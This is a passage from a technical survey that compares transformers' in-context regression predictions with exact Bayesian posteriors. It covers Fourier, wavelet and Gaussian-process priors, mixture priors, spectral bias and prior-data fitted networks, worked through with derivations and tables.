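Theory suggests that computing the basis need not take many layers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) constructed attention layers that multiply entries of the prompt, and used them to compute the powers 1, x, x², …, x^d exactly. The number of layers grows only with log d, because multiplying two powers can double the degree. The double-angle formula, cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, similarly doubles the frequency of a cosine, so four doublings would be enough to get past frequency 10.

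The regression step in this construction is much weaker than the posterior mean. It is a single layer of linear attention, which predicts

(1/k) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x),

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, also analysed a learned feature map followed by linear attention, and noted that such a layer amounts to one step of gradient descent. On the Fourier prior, even with perfect features and the best step size, one step leaves a normalised error of 0.49 after 21 examples, about the same as on dense linear functions. A transformer that comes close to the exact posterior mean must therefore do more.

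Hsu and colleagues prove an error bound that falls as 1/n with the number of examples n, plus a term for the finite training set. They tested it on random polynomials of degree 4, training on up to 32,000 prompts. A model with ReLU attention and a final linear layer had about the same error as one with standard attention, while one with only linear attention improved more slowly. The errors fell at least as fast as the bound. But five noiseless examples determine a polynomial of degree 4, so the posterior mean has no error after that. Meeting a 1/n bound is therefore a much weaker result than matching the posterior.

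### Reading off the frequencies

An error curve doesn't show which frequencies a prediction contains. To find out, Panwar and colleagues held the examples fixed, queried the transformer across the interval, and took a discrete Fourier transform of the resulting curve g. With M evenly spaced query points x_m, where M is large enough to resolve the fastest waves, the transform gives

Aₙ = (2/M) Σ g(x_m) cos(nπx_m/5) and Bₙ = (2/M) Σ g(x_m) sin(nπx_m/5).

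The strength of frequency n is √(Aₙ² + Bₙ²). Every frequency completes a whole number of cycles over the interval, so the product of two different waves averages to zero and each sum isolates one wave. The method is analogous to computing implied weights for linear functions.

With a single example, the exact answer is easy to work out. The prediction is y₁K(x, x₁)/11, so all ten frequencies have the same strength, |y₁|/11. Suppose the example is x = 0 and y = 5.5. The best prediction is then

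½ + ½ Σₙ cos(nπx/5).

The curve is a narrow spike with ripples around it. It equals 5.5 at x = 0, falls to zero at x = 0.5 and reaches −0.89 at x = 0.7. A method biased toward low frequencies would produce a broad hump through the same point.

After two examples (k = 2), the strengths of the ten frequencies in the prediction for a single prompt depend on the distance between the inputs, but their averages over prompts are almost equal. Panwar and colleagues found similar average strengths in both the transformer and the exact predictor. At k = 21, the examples determine every coefficient, so any frequency absent from the function behind the prompt has disappeared from the prediction by then.

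A preference for simple functions matters only while several functions fit the examples equally well. At k = 2, when almost nothing about the function is known, the low frequencies were no stronger than the high ones, although a transformer that favoured low frequencies should have made them stronger. Some frequencies disappeared later, but that isn't evidence of a preference either, because by then they no longer fit the data. If the test functions contain only low frequencies, the predictions will become smoother as k grows, even for a predictor with no preference.

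This result is a little surprising, because neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first during training. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes this tendency, called spectral bias, and reports that researchers have observed it across many architectures and datasets. The low-frequency part of the error shrinks much faster than the high-frequency part, which can remain even after the loss has almost stopped falling. But spectral bias concerns how a network's weights change during training, while the Fourier experiment concerns how a trained network's predictions change as it receives more examples. Training on a prior that gives every frequency the same variance seems to leave little spectral bias in those predictions.

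The strengths alone would not prove that the transformer finds the posterior mean, because they don't show where each wave peaks. The transformer's low error supplies the missing evidence, since misplaced waves would make its predictions much worse. The experiment also covers only a prior in which all frequencies are equally likely, whereas a prior that mixes different frequency ranges can itself favour low frequencies.

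### Haar wavelets and monomials

Panwar and colleagues also tested Haar wavelets, which have jumps, unlike smooth sines and cosines. A Haar wavelet is positive on one half of an interval, negative by the same amount on the other half, and zero elsewhere. Wide wavelets set the coarse shape of a function, and narrow ones add detail. The standard transformer had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for both a larger model and the exact predictor.

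Some of the error is therefore unavoidable, and a complete Haar basis shows where such error comes from. The constant and all the wavelets down to a given width produce functions that are constant on each of M equal bins. If every basis function has the same average square and the weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the values in different bins are independent. The posterior mean is then the output of any example in the same bin as the query, or zero if there is none. Errors come only from bins without an example, so the normalised error after k examples is (1 − 1/M)^k. With 16 bins, it is 0.07 after 41 examples.

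The standard model's additional 0.11 is a Bayes gap. Attention is well suited to finding an example in the right bin and copying its output, so the harder part is probably locating the edges of the bins. GPT-2's feedforward layers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* notes that smooth activations produce smooth outputs. Such a network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope and will make errors near every edge. Since the larger model closed the gap, limited capacity is a reasonable explanation, though the larger model may have been easier to train.

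The third basis consists of monomials of degree two, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. Panwar and colleagues fixed one set of these monomials for all prompts and drew new weights for each prompt. The transformer came close to the exact predictor, which fits weights only for the chosen monomials, and did better than a Lasso fitted over all monomials of degree two.

The transformer did no better than the Lasso on most three-sparse prompts, but the support changed with each of those prompts. Here the support is the same throughout training, so the network's weights can store it. Suppose the fixed set contains 20 of the 210 such products of 20 inputs. The exact predictor then needs 20 noiseless examples. The Lasso has to find the 20 products among all 210, and would need about 120 examples by the recovery bound used earlier for Gaussian measurements.

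So the comparison with the Lasso mostly measures the value of knowing the support, rather than how well the network searches for one. Knowing the support also has a drawback, as with strong heredity in LinearPFN, because a transformer that computed the posterior mean exactly would fail on functions built from any other products.

Guo and colleagues tested a case between a fixed basis and a sparse search by drawing each prompt's function from one of several fixed bases, so the network had to infer which basis was in use. The transformers approached the Bayes-optimal error, but less closely than with a single basis.

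### Random Fourier features in ten dimensions

The transformer failed most clearly on random Fourier features, which are waves of the form cos(ω·x + δ), where the vector ω sets the wave's direction and frequency and δ shifts it. Panwar and colleagues drew the ω's and δ's at random, fixed them for all prompts, and drew new Gaussian weights for each prompt. The transformer did well when the input had one or four dimensions, but with ten dimensions its error stayed high and fell little after about 15 examples.

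The exact predictor's error would not level off after 15 examples like this. Suppose there are D waves, and the inputs and the ω's are standard Gaussian. In ten dimensions, different waves are then almost uncorrelated, and the exact predictor's normalised error after k noiseless examples is about 1 − k/D. This error falls linearly to zero, though slowly if D is large.

Input dimension alone can't explain the failure, since Guo and colleagues used 20-dimensional inputs, as many as 80 features and a network of the same size. Their experiment is the closest later test, and the ten-dimensional result seems to have no published replication. The two bases differ in how quickly their features vary. In ten dimensions, ω·x has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a wave goes through about two cycles across the range of most inputs, while a ReLU unit bends only once.

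The table compares the three dimensions under the same assumptions. The second column gives the share of the prior variance that a constant plus a linear function can explain. The third column concerns a general smoothing method, discussed below.

| Input dimension | Constant and linear share | Extra data needed to halve the error by smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.4 times as many examples |
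| 4 | 26% | 4 times |
| 10 | 2% | 11 times |

For a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, the share is about 80% in any dimension. A network that has learned only linear regression therefore already captures most of a sum of ReLU units or of one-dimensional waves, but almost nothing of waves in ten dimensions.

Limited capacity seems an unlikely explanation if D is moderate. Ten or twenty hidden units can approximate two cycles of a cosine fairly well, and each feedforward layer of the standard model has 1,024, enough for about 50 waves. The remaining layers would then only need to do ordinary linear regression, which they can do. With several hundred waves, the network might be too small.

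Finding the waves in training is much harder. Suppose a hidden unit has learned a wave whose direction is at right angles to the true one, and both ω's have typical length. The correlation between the two waves is below 0.0001, so turning the unit slightly towards the true direction barely changes the loss, and gradient descent makes little progress. For two ReLU units at right angles, the correlation is about 0.32. In one dimension, even two waves with unrelated frequencies have an average correlation of about 0.58 when their shifts match. These numbers suggest that training is the main obstacle and that the choice of basis is the reason.

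If the network fails to learn the waves, it can still use the smoothness of the functions. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that do this by giving more weight to examples near the query. When nothing is known except that the function has smoothness α in d dimensions, the best possible error from n examples falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)). The last column of the table uses this rate with α = 2, roughly the case of functions with two bounded derivatives. Smoothing works well in one dimension, but in ten dimensions halving the error takes 11 times as many examples, so smoothing would help little with a prompt of ordinary length. Smoothing could explain why the network does well in low dimensions even if it never learns the exact basis there either.

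Three experiments would help to distinguish these explanations. The first would give the network the values of the waves as inputs, so that it need not learn them. If it then matched the exact predictor, the regression step would not have caused the original failure. The second would train a larger network on the original task to test capacity. The third would start training with very short ω's, which make the waves nearly linear, and gradually lengthen them, much as Garg and colleagues started with low-dimensional linear functions. If the 12-layer model then succeeded in ten dimensions, training must have caused its original failure.

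## Where a preference for simple functions comes from

When the prior gave all ten Fourier frequencies the same variance, the transformer's predictions showed no preference for the low ones. Transformers trained on other tasks favour simpler functions when several fit the examples. This preference can come from the prior, if simple functions are common in the training prompts. It can also come from the marginal likelihood, which favours function classes that make narrow predictions, even if all classes are equally common. Exact Bayesian inference includes both effects. Training could add another preference if gradient descent finds some predictors more easily than the posterior mean.

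### A mixture with more low frequencies

Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of ten Fourier classes. For each prompt, they chose a maximum frequency M from 1 to 10 with equal probability, then drew random coefficients for a constant and for the frequencies 1 to M. Every function therefore includes frequency 1, but only a tenth include frequency 10. After a few examples, low frequencies dominated the model's predictions. With more examples, its predictions reflected the function's true range of frequencies.

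The prior has the same tilt. Suppose the outputs are scaled so that every class has variance 1. The constant and the M frequencies then each contribute 1/(M + 1), so the average variance of frequency n over the whole mixture is

(1/10) Σ 1/(M + 1), summed over M from n to 10.

The prior variance for frequency 1 is (1/10)(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) = 0.202. For frequency 10 only the last term remains, which gives 0.009, so frequency 1 has about 22 times the prior variance.

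The exact ratio in the experiment is uncertain. Panwar and colleagues say they scaled the outputs to unit variance, but they list the maximum frequency, M, as the divisor for the Fourier weights. Dividing by M leaves a variance of (M + 1)/M², which falls from 2 for M = 1 to 0.11 for M = 10, and raises the ratio to 155. If they divided the weights by 10 for every class, the ratio would be 10. The prior favours low frequencies in all these cases. But if the variances differ, a network could partly infer the frequency range from the size of the outputs, without using the shape of the function.

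### The exact posterior for the mixture

With equal variances, class M has the kernel

K_M(x, x′) = [1 + Σₙ cos(nπ(x − x′)/5)]/(M + 1),

where n runs from 1 to M. Let C_M be the matrix of this kernel's values between the examples, and c_M(x) the list of its values between the examples and a new input x. The posterior mean is

Σ_M p_M c_M(x)ᵀ C_M⁻¹ y, with p_M proportional to N(y; 0, C_M).

Adding a tiny noise variance to the diagonal of C_M keeps the formula usable when a class has fewer coefficients than examples. Without noise, class M can fit any 2M + 1 examples with distinct inputs. The next example normally rules the class out if it is too small. If the class still fits, it has to be the true one, because examples from a larger class would fit it with probability zero.

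After one example, the ten classes are still equally probable, because they all give the output the same variance. The strength of frequency n in the prediction is |y₁| times its prior variance, so frequency 1 is exactly 22 times as strong as frequency 10. A strong preference for low frequencies is therefore correct when the prompt is short.

Panwar and colleagues did not compute this posterior. They compared the transformer with two least-squares fits, one given the true M and one using all ten frequencies. The transformer's error was between the errors of the two fits, and for prompts with fewer than 20 examples it was much lower than the ten-frequency fit's error.

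Checking that a transformer's error lies between those of the two fits is a weak test of whether it matches the posterior mean. With equal variances and ten examples, the fit given M has an average error of about 0.2, and the ten-frequency fit has an error of about 0.5. The posterior mean's error must be at or below about 0.3, because a simple rule achieves that. The rule uses a class with at most four frequencies if one fits all ten examples, and otherwise fits all ten frequencies. A transformer with an error of 0.4 would therefore pass the test but do much worse than the posterior mean. Computing the posterior mean exactly takes only ten small matrix inversions per prompt, so a direct comparison is practical.

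*Learning Source Structure* reports this kind of test for sequences of symbols. The researchers trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of random sequences and computed the exact prediction, which weights each family's prediction by its posterior probability. After four symbols, the two-layer transformers lost about 0.02 bits relative to the exact prediction, and the four-layer transformers lost 0.005 bits in one training run and 0.003 in another. So a transformer can come very close to the exact posterior of a mixture, at least on this task.

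### Reversing the tilt

To check that the preference came from the prior, Panwar and colleagues built a mixture that favours high frequencies. Each class contained all the frequencies from a minimum up to 5, and the minimum was equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Frequency 5 therefore appeared in every function, while frequency 1 appeared in only a fifth of them. If each class has a total variance of 1, split equally among its frequencies, frequency 5 has a prior variance of (1/5)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 0.46, about 11 times that of frequency 1. After a few examples, the model trained on this mixture strongly favoured frequencies near 5.

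They concluded that the preference comes entirely from the training data. The reversal rules out a strong built-in preference for low frequencies, but a moderate one could go unnoticed. Suppose the network multiplied the strength of low frequencies relative to high ones by a factor b. After one example, frequency 1 would be 22b times as strong as frequency 10 in the original mixture, and frequency 5 would be 11/b times as strong as frequency 1 in the reversed one. With b = 3, the network would still favor frequency 1 in the original mixture and frequency 5 in the reversed one, as the prior does. The single-class experiment is better evidence that b is close to 1, because even a small built-in preference would show there.

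### Why the narrower class wins when both fit

The marginal likelihood begins to matter with the second example. If the two inputs are 0.5 apart, the function's values at them have a correlation of 0.98 under the class with M = 1 and are uncorrelated under the class with M = 10. If both outputs are 1, their joint density is 0.44 under M = 1 and 0.06 under M = 10, so the evidence favours M = 1 by about seven to one. Both classes can fit the two points perfectly, but the M = 1 class puts most of its probability on pairs of nearly equal values. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the evidence favours M = 10 by more than 10¹⁶ to one.

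This effect is known as the Bayesian Occam's razor. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces it in machine learning to David MacKay, who explained in the early 1990s that complicated models "spread their predictions thinly". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that simplicity depends on how one represents the hypotheses. For example, a function with a single jump may need one Haar wavelet but many Fourier frequencies.

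*It's all in your head* also discusses whether to penalise complex models further. An extra penalty would not help these transformers, since the posterior already gives the lowest expected loss.

### Ten weights or twenty

*In-Context Occam's Razor* tests the effect with linear functions. Half of the training functions use all d inputs, with standard Gaussian weights, and the other half use only the first d/2. The larger class includes every function in the smaller one, since its last d/2 weights can be zero. With d = 20, each class contains a function that perfectly fits ten examples from a ten-weight function.

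Let A₁₀ hold the first ten coordinates of the k inputs, and A₂₀ all twenty. In each class, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance A Aᵀ. For up to ten examples, the posterior odds in favour of ten weights are therefore

√(det A₂₀A₂₀ᵀ / det A₁₀A₁₀ᵀ) · exp(½‖w₂₀‖² − ½‖w₁₀‖²),

where w₁₀ and w₂₀ are the shortest weight vectors with which each class fits the examples.

The square root compares the volumes over which the two classes spread their outputs, and favours the smaller class. The exponential favours the larger class, which can also use any ten-weight fit, so its shortest fit is never longer than the smaller class's and is usually shorter. *In-Context Occam's Razor* states this inequality backwards, but its conclusion still holds because the square root has a much bigger effect. After ten examples from a ten-weight function, the square root is typically about 1,650, and the exponential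 reduces this by a factor of about 12.

| Examples from a ten-weight function | Typical odds for ten weights | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 135 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 11 | certain | 1 |

The odds in the table are geometric means over prompts. They partly reflect the size of the outputs, because the functions with twenty weights have outputs with twice the variance. If the outputs were rescaled to equal variance, the odds after ten examples would still be about 50 to 1.

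If the function has ten weights, the eleventh example rules out the twenty-weight alternative. The eleven outputs satisfy an exact linear relation, which outputs from a twenty-weight function satisfy with probability zero. *In-Context Occam's Razor* derives a very large but finite ratio by comparing a density over ten dimensions with a density over k ≥ 11 dimensions. This ratio can't be the posterior odds, because it depends on the units of the outputs. Multiplying every output by c changes the ratio by a factor of c^(k − 10). The actual odds are infinite, so the preference for the simpler function is stronger here than the paper claims.

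Between 11 and 19 examples, the posterior mean is the ten-weight fit if the function has ten weights, and the twenty-weight fit with the smallest norm otherwise. The researchers compared transformers of Garg and colleagues' 12-layer design with both fits on 2,000 prompts. The predictions stayed closest to the twenty-weight fit on twenty-weight functions, but were much closer to the ten-weight fit on ten-weight functions, even though both fits matched the examples. On ten-weight functions, the twenty-weight fit still has a normalised error of 0.25 after 15 examples, while the ten-weight fit has none. With fewer than ten examples, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two fits, and the experiment did not test whether the transformer combines them in the right proportions.

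The researchers also trained a transformer only on functions that use all the inputs. It then followed the full fit on every prompt, even when half of the true weights were zero. The posterior mean would do the same, because a Gaussian prior over all the weights gives zero probability to a vector with half its weights at exactly zero. If the architecture itself favoured functions with fewer nonzero weights, the transformer should have departed from the full fit on those prompts.

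The paper also suggests that the preference for simple functions may be inherent in transformers trained on varied tasks, and cites a test on GPT-4. Given examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. But nobody knows GPT-4's prior over such rules, and copying may be more common in its training text.

### Tasks that training fails to learn

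The evidence that transformers add no preference of their own comes from networks that learned their task, but some networks did not. When Panwar and colleagues raised the maximum frequency of the reversed mixture from 5 to 10, the model failed to learn the task. Even with a maximum of 5, training was much slower than on the mixture with more low frequencies.

Limited capacity does not easily explain these failures. In the single-class experiment, every function contained frequency 10, and the standard network came close to the posterior mean. The classes in the reversed mixture have at most 20 coefficients, one fewer than the functions in that experiment. The amount of slowly varying signal predicts the results better. The table gives the share of the prior variance in the constant and frequencies 1 and 2, again with equal variances.

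| Training functions | Share in the slowest components | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with more low frequencies, up to 10 | 56% | Learned |
| Single class, frequencies 1 to 10 | 27% | Learned |
| Mixture with more high frequencies, up to 5 | 13% | Learned slowly |
| Mixture with more high frequencies, up to 10 | 3% | Not learned |

Spectral bias would explain this order. If a network learns slow waves first and builds on them to learn faster ones, a task with almost no slow waves gives it little to build on. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) distinguishes spectral bias from preferences that come from architectural choices, such as the activation function. Four cases can't establish the explanation, and the cutoff at frequency 2 is arbitrary. Still, the cases show how training can limit which priors a transformer learns, even if it doesn't bias the predictions once the transformer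 has learned one.

A transformer trained by Panwar and colleagues failed in another way on a mixture of dense and sparse linear functions. Half of the functions had 20 Gaussian weights, and half had only three nonzero weights. Under the exact posterior, four noiseless examples are enough to tell the two kinds apart. But the transformer at first followed least squares on every prompt, as though all the functions were dense.

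The cause seems to be the scale of the outputs. Dense functions have variance 20 and sparse ones have variance 3, so sparse prompts account for only 3/23, or 13%, of the loss that least squares leaves. Once a network has learned least squares, learning about sparsity would reduce its loss only slightly. Rescaling the outputs to equal variance fixed the problem, and so did making 87% of the training functions sparse. Both changes balance the loss between sparse and dense functions. In the second case, 0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6. After rescaling, the model matched least squares on dense prompts and the Lasso on sparse ones. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) similarly reports that a model trained on a mixture was nearly identical to the specialised models on very sparse and very dense functions.

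Oversampling sparse functions changes the prior, but the original prior already made half the functions sparse, so its posterior mean would also have used sparsity. A cleaner test of the effect of training comes from a model trained on 87% sparse functions without the usual gradual increase in difficulty. It still followed least squares after 500,000 steps, but its error on sparse prompts then dropped suddenly, and by 800,000 steps it had learned both tasks. The network and the prior stayed the same, so only the amount of training can explain the change.

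A mixture of dense and sign weights needed no rescaling, which fits this account because both kinds of function have variance 20. When Panwar and colleagues tested the model trained on this mixture with outputs rescaled to variance 1, it treated the sign vectors as dense. The exact posterior would do the same, because rescaling turns the sign weights into ±0.22, which the prior allows for dense vectors but not for sign vectors. Panwar and colleagues instead saw the result as a possible failure to generalise.

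### Simple methods and simple functions

Training can favour methods that are easy to learn without favouring simple functions. In the failed dense-and-sparse mixture, training favoured least squares, a simple method, which the model used on every prompt. But least squares generally gives nonzero values to all 20 weights, so the predicted functions were not simple.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes training as a trade-off between the loss and the complexity of the solution. Simpler solutions appear early, and more complex ones that fit better replace them later. The paper's model has three fitted variables and reproduces transformers' predictions almost perfectly across a range of settings. However, a bias towards simplicity is built into the model, so the close match doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

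Panwar and colleagues found the same order in another experiment. They trained transformers on noisy linear functions with eight weights, drawing the weight vectors from a fixed list instead of a continuous Gaussian. When the list held between 128 and 2,048 vectors, the network first matched ridge regression, which is optimal for weights drawn from the Gaussian, and only later started to use the list. Panwar and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian is simpler to learn than a long list of vectors.

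With 4,096 or more vectors, the network matched ridge regression until training ended. Training used 128 million prompts, so with 4,096 vectors, each came up about 31,000 times. Identifying one of them from the exact posterior takes at least five examples at this noise level, and the prompts had 15. The network therefore failed to use available information, and predicted as though the prior were broader than it was.

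Something similar happened with functions that are sums of three Fourier frequencies chosen from 20. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, and a network trained on only 100 of them did as well on unseen sets as on those it was trained on. That is useful if new sets might come up, but the posterior under the training prior would give probability only to the original 100.

*Learning Source Structure* gives a further example, using sequences with hidden structure. In one task, each symbol stands for a pair of independent components, under a code that changes with every sequence. Loss is measured in bits per symbol relative to a predictor that is given the true probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the exact posterior loses 0.038 bits, and a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs loses 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134, so they had gained nothing from the hidden structure,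 while eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.

Training can also favour functions that are too simple. *In-Context Occam's Razor* describes transformers trained on sequences built from three symbols, where each symbol depends on either the previous one or the previous three. The share of simpler sequences ranged from 10% to 90%, and the transformers learned to predict them even when they were rare. As that share grew, the transformers took longer to learn the complex sequences, and at high shares they tended to predict them from the last symbol alone.

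The prior can't explain this failure, because a 90% share gives the simpler kind prior odds of only nine to one, while 300 symbols from a typical complex sequence favour the complex kind by, on a rough estimate, far more than a billion to one. Larger training batches, which contain more complex sequences per step, reduced the problem. A six-layer network with a width of 30 learned only the simpler kind, while the wider versions eventually learned both.

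## Gaussian-process functions with known and unknown kernel settings

A network can predict the right mean but the wrong uncertainty. Gaussian processes are a good test of both, because the exact posterior has a formula for the mean and variance at every input. Under a Gaussian process, a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The Fourier prior is also a Gaussian process, but 21 noiseless examples determine its functions completely, whereas the kernels below always leave some uncertainty.

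### The posterior mean and variance

As before, let C be the matrix of kernel values between the examples, and c(x) the list of kernel values between the examples and a new input x. If the outputs y have noise variance σ², the posterior mean and variance of f(x) are

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹y,

v(x) = K(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹c(x).

A new noisy output at x has variance v(x) + σ².

The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly unrelated. Suppose ℓ = 1 and the only example is a noiseless value of 1 at x = 0. At x = 1, the kernel value is e^(−½) = 0.61, so the prediction has mean 0.61 and variance 1 − 0.61² = 0.63. At x = 3, the kernel value is 0.01, so the prediction is almost the same as with no examples.

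The mean is a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights depend only on the inputs and can be negative. If there is another example at x = −1, the prediction at x = 1 is 0.83 times the output at 0 minus 0.37 times the output at −1. A function that rose from −1 to 0 is therefore likely to be higher at 1 than we would predict from the output at 0 alone. The variance falls to 0.55, whatever the two outputs are.

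### A fixed kernel

Müller and colleagues started with a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.6 and very little noise. Their network adds an encoding of each example's input to an encoding of its output. It has no positional encodings, so the order of the examples cannot affect the prediction. The prediction for each query depends on the examples but not on other queries. The network outputs the binned distribution described earlier.

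With one-dimensional inputs, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to those of the exact posterior. Müller and colleagues then tested the network on five-dimensional inputs with up to 2,000 examples, using 1,000 fresh datasets of each size. Its log loss was close to that of the exact posterior, and the gap shrank as they trained the network on more datasets. They plotted this gap but did not report it as a number.

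Results from a similar prior put an upper limit on the gap in one dimension. In *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025) trained transformers on outputs whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. (They list 0.01 as the variance, but their transformers' losses are well below −0.88, the lowest expected log loss possible with that variance.) With a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest possible expected loss is ½ log(2πe × 0.01²) = −3.19. A transformer with standard attention reached −2.63, and one with the modified attention described below reached −3.11, so their gaps are at most 0.56 and 0.08 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. A Gaussian forecast with the right variance has a gap of 0.08 if its mean is always off by 0.4 standard deviations.

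### Unknown kernel settings

People rarely know the right length scale, output scale or noise level, so they give these settings a prior too. The exact prediction then averages over the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average has no closed form when the settings are continuous. If only finitely many settings are possible, it is a mixture of Gaussian predictions, as Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) note in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*.

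For example, suppose the length scale is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the function equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The marginal likelihoods are 0.067 and 0.199, so the longer length scale has a posterior probability of 0.75. The predictions at x = 2 are:

| Length scale | Posterior probability | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
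| Average over both | – | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The usual shortcut is to fit the settings by choosing the most probable ones and treating them as certain. Here that gives a variance of 0.09, less than a quarter of the correct value. The exact prediction isn't Gaussian, since it has a narrow peak near 0.79 on top of a much wider curve. Its variance also now depends on the outputs. If they had been 1 and −1, the evidence would have favoured the shorter length scale by about 740 to one, and the variance at x = 2 would have been 0.99.

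Müller and colleagues studied this problem with a Matérn kernel, which produces rougher functions than the squared exponential, and continuous priors on all three settings. They compared the network with two other methods: fitting the settings, and averaging predictions over settings that NUTS sampled from their posterior. The network had the lowest log loss. It was more than 200 times faster than fitting and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS, although NUTS ran on a CPU.

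Log loss can rank these methods even though nobody can compute the exact prediction. As shown earlier, expected log loss is the expected divergence from the exact prediction plus an entropy that is the same for every method, so the entropy cancels when we subtract one loss from another. In the example above, the expected loss is 2.14 for the fitted Gaussian and 0.96 for a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, so the second Gaussian's expected divergence from the exact prediction is about 1.2 nats smaller. This comparison doesn't show how far either Gaussian is from the exact prediction.

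The network approximated the posterior better than the particular alternatives tested, but its lower loss than NUTS doesn't mean that it found the posterior. NUTS approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough, and the comparison included runs with only eight warm-up steps and eight samples.

The test functions also came from the network's own training prior. *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) instead varies the true length scale from 0.021 to 2 and compares a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process refitted to each dataset. With 20 examples per input dimension, the network did worse, especially in low dimensions. The paper attributes the smaller difference in high dimensions to sparse data, since 200 examples in ten dimensions are equivalent to a grid with fewer than two points per axis. A refitted Gaussian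 process can adopt the length scale that best fits the data, while the network still relies on its training prior.

A broader training prior should help with this. *α-PFN* (2026) describes a network trained on 100 million datasets with one to six input dimensions. Each dimension has its own random length scale, and the noise level and average output are also random. The median length scale grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, from 0.47 for one dimension to 1.16 for six.

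Müller and colleagues also trained networks on a prior made of small neural networks with random weights, whose posterior has no closed form. The trained networks reached the same log loss as two standard methods in much less time. They were about 1,000 times faster than variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and about 10,000 times faster than NUTS.

### Prompts longer than those in training

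A trained network can also take prompts longer than those used in training. An early version of TabPFN was trained on at most about 1,000 examples per dataset, yet its predictions kept improving when it was given more. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) tried to explain this. Under certain conditions on the prior, the exact posterior gets steadily closer to the best prediction the prior allows as examples are added. But nothing in training makes the network follow the posterior at lengths it wasn't trained on.

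Nagler therefore treats the trained network as a fixed rule that turns any dataset into a prediction. For a given true function, the variance part of the error is how much the predictions vary across datasets of n examples. The bias is any difference between the average prediction and the truth.

The variance vanishes as the number of examples n grows if replacing one example changes the prediction by at most a constant times n^(−α), with α above ½. The predictions then deviate from their average by at most about n^(½−α). In a one-layer transformer, attention gives each example a weight of order 1/n, so the deviation shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the network learned in training.

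The bias may not vanish as the number of examples grows. Nagler proves that for it to vanish across a rich enough set of functions, the predictions must become local, so that distant examples eventually stop affecting them. A fixed attention layer can't achieve this, because it always gives distant examples some weight. Averaging all outputs within 0.3 of the query has the same problem. For f(x) = x² and evenly spread inputs, the prediction at zero approaches 0.03 instead of 0. Narrowing the window as the data grow would remove this bias.

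In a simulation with five inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, TabPFN's variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Its bias fell until there were about 1,000 examples, then levelled off above zero. When Nagler gave the network only the nearest neighbours of each query, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

The theorem covers only one-layer transformers, though Nagler expects deeper transformers to behave similarly. A Bayesian predictor doesn't have to be local. For the Fourier prior, the exact posterior uses examples from the whole interval, and its error still reaches zero. This bias differs from the Bayes gap because the bias measures distance from the true function. The exact posterior mean has this bias too. In the first example above, it predicts 0.61 at x = 1 for every function that equals 1 at x = 0.

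### Attention based only on the inputs

In the network of Müller and colleagues, attention compares vectors that each combine an example's input and output, so the outputs affect how much weight each example gets. In a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the weights depend only on the inputs. Sharma and colleagues proposed decoupled-value attention, which computes the weights from the inputs and uses them to combine information from the outputs.

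They trained small transformers with both kinds of attention on squared-exponential priors with a fixed length scale. The squared errors in the table are in units of 10⁻⁴ and can be compared only within a row, because the priors differ between rows.

| Input dimension | Error, Gaussian process | Error, standard attention | Error, decoupled | Log loss, standard | Log loss, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
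| 1 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.23 | −2.63 | −3.11 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 1.97 | −2.41 | −2.91 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 2.43 | 0.28 | −2.04 | −4.05 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 35.6 | 4.98 | −0.81 | −1.37 |

The change made little difference to squared error in one or two dimensions, but log loss still improved by about half a nat. Most of that improvement must have come from better uncertainty estimates. In five dimensions, squared error fell to about a ninth of its previous value but was still eight times that of the Gaussian process. In ten dimensions, it fell from ten times the Gaussian process's error to 1.4 times.

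The Gaussian process is only an approximate reference, because Sharma and colleagues fitted it to the examples. In two dimensions, a convolutional network with standard attention had an error of 1.23, slightly below the Gaussian process's 1.29. A network could have a lower error than the exact posterior mean only by chance.

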